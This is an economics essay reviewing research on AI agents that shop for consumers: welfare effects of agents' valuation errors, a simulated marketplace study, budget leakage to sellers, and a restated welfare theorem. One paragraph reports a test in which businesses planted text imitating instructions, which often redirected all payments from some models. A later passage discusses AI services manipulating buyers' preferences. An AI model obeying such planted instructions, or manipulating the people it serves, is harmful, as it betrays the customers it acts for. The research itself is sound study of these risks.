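Some mistakes help consumers as a group. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) shows this for persuasive advertising, and Hadfield and Koh apply the result to AI buyers.

The monopoly bakery's cakes cost $2 each to make. Sixty customers would pay $10 for a cake and forty would pay $6, so the bakery charges $10 and makes a profit of $480. Suppose the forty customers' AI agents overvalue a cake by $1. The bakery can now sell a hundred cakes at $7 and make a profit of $500, so it cuts its price. The sixty customers who would pay $10 save $3 each, or $180 in total. The other forty pay $7 for a cake that is worth $6 to them, so they lose $40. Customers as a group are $140 better off.

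A larger mistake would hurt them. If the agents overvalued a cake by $4, the bakery would keep its price at $10 and sell to everyone. It would earn $800, the forty customers would lose $160 between them, and the other sixty would gain nothing.

In Dai and Koh's example, consumers' values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a monopoly charges 0.50. If someone who wanted to help consumers decided whom to persuade and by how much, the price would fall to about 0.27. If the goal were instead to maximize the seller's profit, the price would rise to about 0.82. In both cases, the people persuaded pay more than the product was worth to them, but in the first case everyone else gains from the lower price.

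The result depends on market power. In the competitive bread market, when all the agents overvalued bread, they only raised its price. An agent's accidental mistakes could also either help or harm buyers, and a seller who could influence them would choose the harmful kind. A more promising method, which Hadfield and Koh attribute to Shota Ichihashi and Alex Smolin, is to design an agent that deliberately biases its recommendations to push a monopoly's price down.

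### How well AI agents shop

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular Mexican dishes, and one or two features, such as live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and a purchase that missed any of them was worth nothing. A customer who paid the average price of $20 for a meal could therefore gain $20 if the restaurant met every requirement, or lose $20 if it lacked the live music they wanted.

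When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items.

More search results made the agents' choices worse. With a hundred results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which better search can't make up for even small errors about what people want. In the model, AI stand-ins look for a partner among an unlimited number of candidates, but when a good match depends on many traits, people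 do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

The Microsoft agents also tended to take the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. This doesn't hurt customers if the offers are equally good, but a restaurant can gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food. Every model had the same bias, so the mistakes wouldn't cancel out even if customers used different models.

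In another test, businesses added fake awards, false warnings about rivals or text that imitated instructions to the agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the business that planted them. A trick that works on one customer's agent is likely to work on other copies of it, so manipulation can also make agents' mistakes correlated.

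These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may shop better. The scoring also exaggerates how much small mistakes matter, since most people would get some value from a good meal without live music. And because businesses didn't adapt to what customers had bought, the experiment measures mistaken purchases but not their effect on prices.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested AI agents in a mock online store where the researchers could vary the products' positions, prices and ratings. The agents saw eight products at a time, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). They often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely, Allouah and colleagues found. This concentration alone doesn't show that the agents chose badly, because people also crowd onto bestsellers. But updating the model could substantially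 change which products sold even though customers' tastes had not changed, which is stronger evidence of error.

Customers who switch to another company's agent may still get many of the same mistakes. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that the leading models have similar designs and learn from largely overlapping data, so they may reproduce average tastes instead of each customer's own. It also notes that researchers know little about how this affects total demand.

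### How sellers respond

An agent needs to know something about a customer to shop well for her, and a seller can learn about her from the way the agent shops. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI agent shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers with budgets from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 trials, the agent received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often took long flights, but no budget. In the other half, it received the budget and was told to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation with the seller and guessed the customer's budget.

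When the agent had a description, each extra dollar in the customer's limit raised the guess by an average of $1.00. When it had a secret budget, the guess rose by only 21 cents. Removing details such as the customer's job from the conversations only lowered the $1.00 figure to 93 cents, because the agent's questions still revealed the customer's limit. For example, an agent shopping for someone on a tight budget might hesitate over a $40 difference in price.

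Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling the agent to be discreet can't solve this problem. They suggest measures such as an intermediary that hides who the customer is, though these would make the service less personal. Real descriptions may reveal less than those in the experiment, since the researchers wrote each one to suggest a particular spending limit. The experiment also measured what a seller could learn but not what it could charge. A seller with strong competitors might not be able to use the information, but a monopoly that knew everyone's limit could take the whole surplus by charging each buyer the most they would pay, as the bread cartel did.

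Sellers may also change their prices in response to a more accurate buyer. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulated two sellers who could make their prices complicated. When the sellers' behavior was fixed, consumers did better with an AI buyer that used a calculator than in a version with disclosure. Once the sellers adapted to each version, consumer surplus was 32.92 with the calculator and at least 53.06 with disclosure. This reversal is uncertain, because resampling the simulated scenarios gave an interval from −13.32 to 33.77, which includes zero. Still, testing a shopping agent against fixed prices can overstate how much it will help people once sellers adapt.

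### Perrier's restatement of the theorem

In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) rewrites the first welfare theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AI systems act with varying degrees of independence. The standard theorem assumes that the people who choose are the people whose welfare counts, and that everything else is a tool. Perrier instead classifies each AI system as a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone else, or an entity whose own welfare counts.

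Perrier also makes welfare depend on more than goods. It depends on people's rights, such as what they may choose and with what protections, and on the rules that govern delegation, manipulation and liability. Equilibrium is then efficient under these conditions, along with the usual ones:

- Every right that affects welfare has a price, is assigned to someone or has legal protection.
- Delegates make choices that their principals, the people they act for, would also have considered best.
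- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless a price or a rule covers the effect.
- Buyers can verify quality and know who is liable.

The proof is the standard one, except that rights can also have prices. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system has welfare. If one did, an allocation that is efficient when only people count could be inefficient, because some change might help the AI system without hurting anyone.

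Perrier also bounds how much a person can lose when her agent has a different objective. Let W be the value of a purchase to her, U the agent's score for it, and D = U − W the agent's error, all in the same units. Let a be the best purchase she could afford and b the one the agent makes. Since the agent chose b, U(b) is at least as large as U(a). Writing U as W + D and rearranging gives

W(a) − W(b) ≤ D(b) − D(a) ≤ 2 × (the largest error on anything she could afford).

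Suppose Ann's agent never misjudges what a cake is worth to her by more than $2, and two cakes have the same price. The agent values the first at $8 when it is worth $10 to her, and the second at $8.50 when it is worth $6.50. It buys the second cake and Ann loses $3.50, which is within the bound of $4. If the agent overvalued every cake by $2, the errors would cancel and it would choose the best one.

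The bound is useful only if the agent is nearly right about everything Ann could buy. One badly overrated product can make the bound enormous, and an agent looking for the highest score is likely to find that product. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, their errors add up, though some of the error may cancel out. The bound also takes prices as given, so it doesn't cover what Ann loses when many agents make the same mistake and drive up the price of bread.

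Perrier's other main concern is an AI system that changes what people want. Suppose an AI service sells Ben cheap bread while manipulating him into craving it. A day with the same bread and no manipulation would be better for him and cost no more, so the proof fails, as it did when he valued quiet that nobody sold. Every market for goods can clear at low prices while people are worse off than they need to be. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the outcome is efficient, though it might be, for instance if stopping the manipulation would make someone else worse off.

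Perrier suggests correcting such effects with taxes, liability or regulation, as governments do with pollution. This would be harder than taxing smoke, because a regulator would have to decide how much the manipulation had harmed Ben, and Ben might sincerely say he was happy with his bread.

One objection is that these are ordinary market failures. A delegate with its own objective resembles an employee who pursues his own aims, manipulation is an externality, and quality that nobody can verify is Akerlof's lemons problem. Perrier accepts this but replies that AI makes these failures larger and more common, and lets them affect people in new ways.

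Most of the restated theorem seems to be old assumptions under new names. Its condition on delegates nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires agents to choose what their principals would have considered best. The condition on rights extends the old assumption of complete markets. The theorem also compares only allocations under the same rules, so an economy could count as efficient even if a better law against manipulation would help everyone.

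The more useful change is to separate the chooser from the person whose welfare counts. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people buy, but an agent's purchases reflect how the agent scores products. If every agent in the bread market overvalued a loaf by $2, an economist relying on purchases would estimate consumer surplus at $18,000 a day, three times its true value of $6,000. Economists have long known that people's own choices can be mistaken too, but delegation to AI gives them another reason to measure welfare separately from purchases.

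Whether AI makes these failures larger is an empirical question, so the theorem can't settle it. The bias toward first offers gives Perrier some support, because models from several companies shared it. But that evidence comes from a simulated market, and showing that AI makes the failures worse would require comparing its mistakes with those people make when they shop for themselves.
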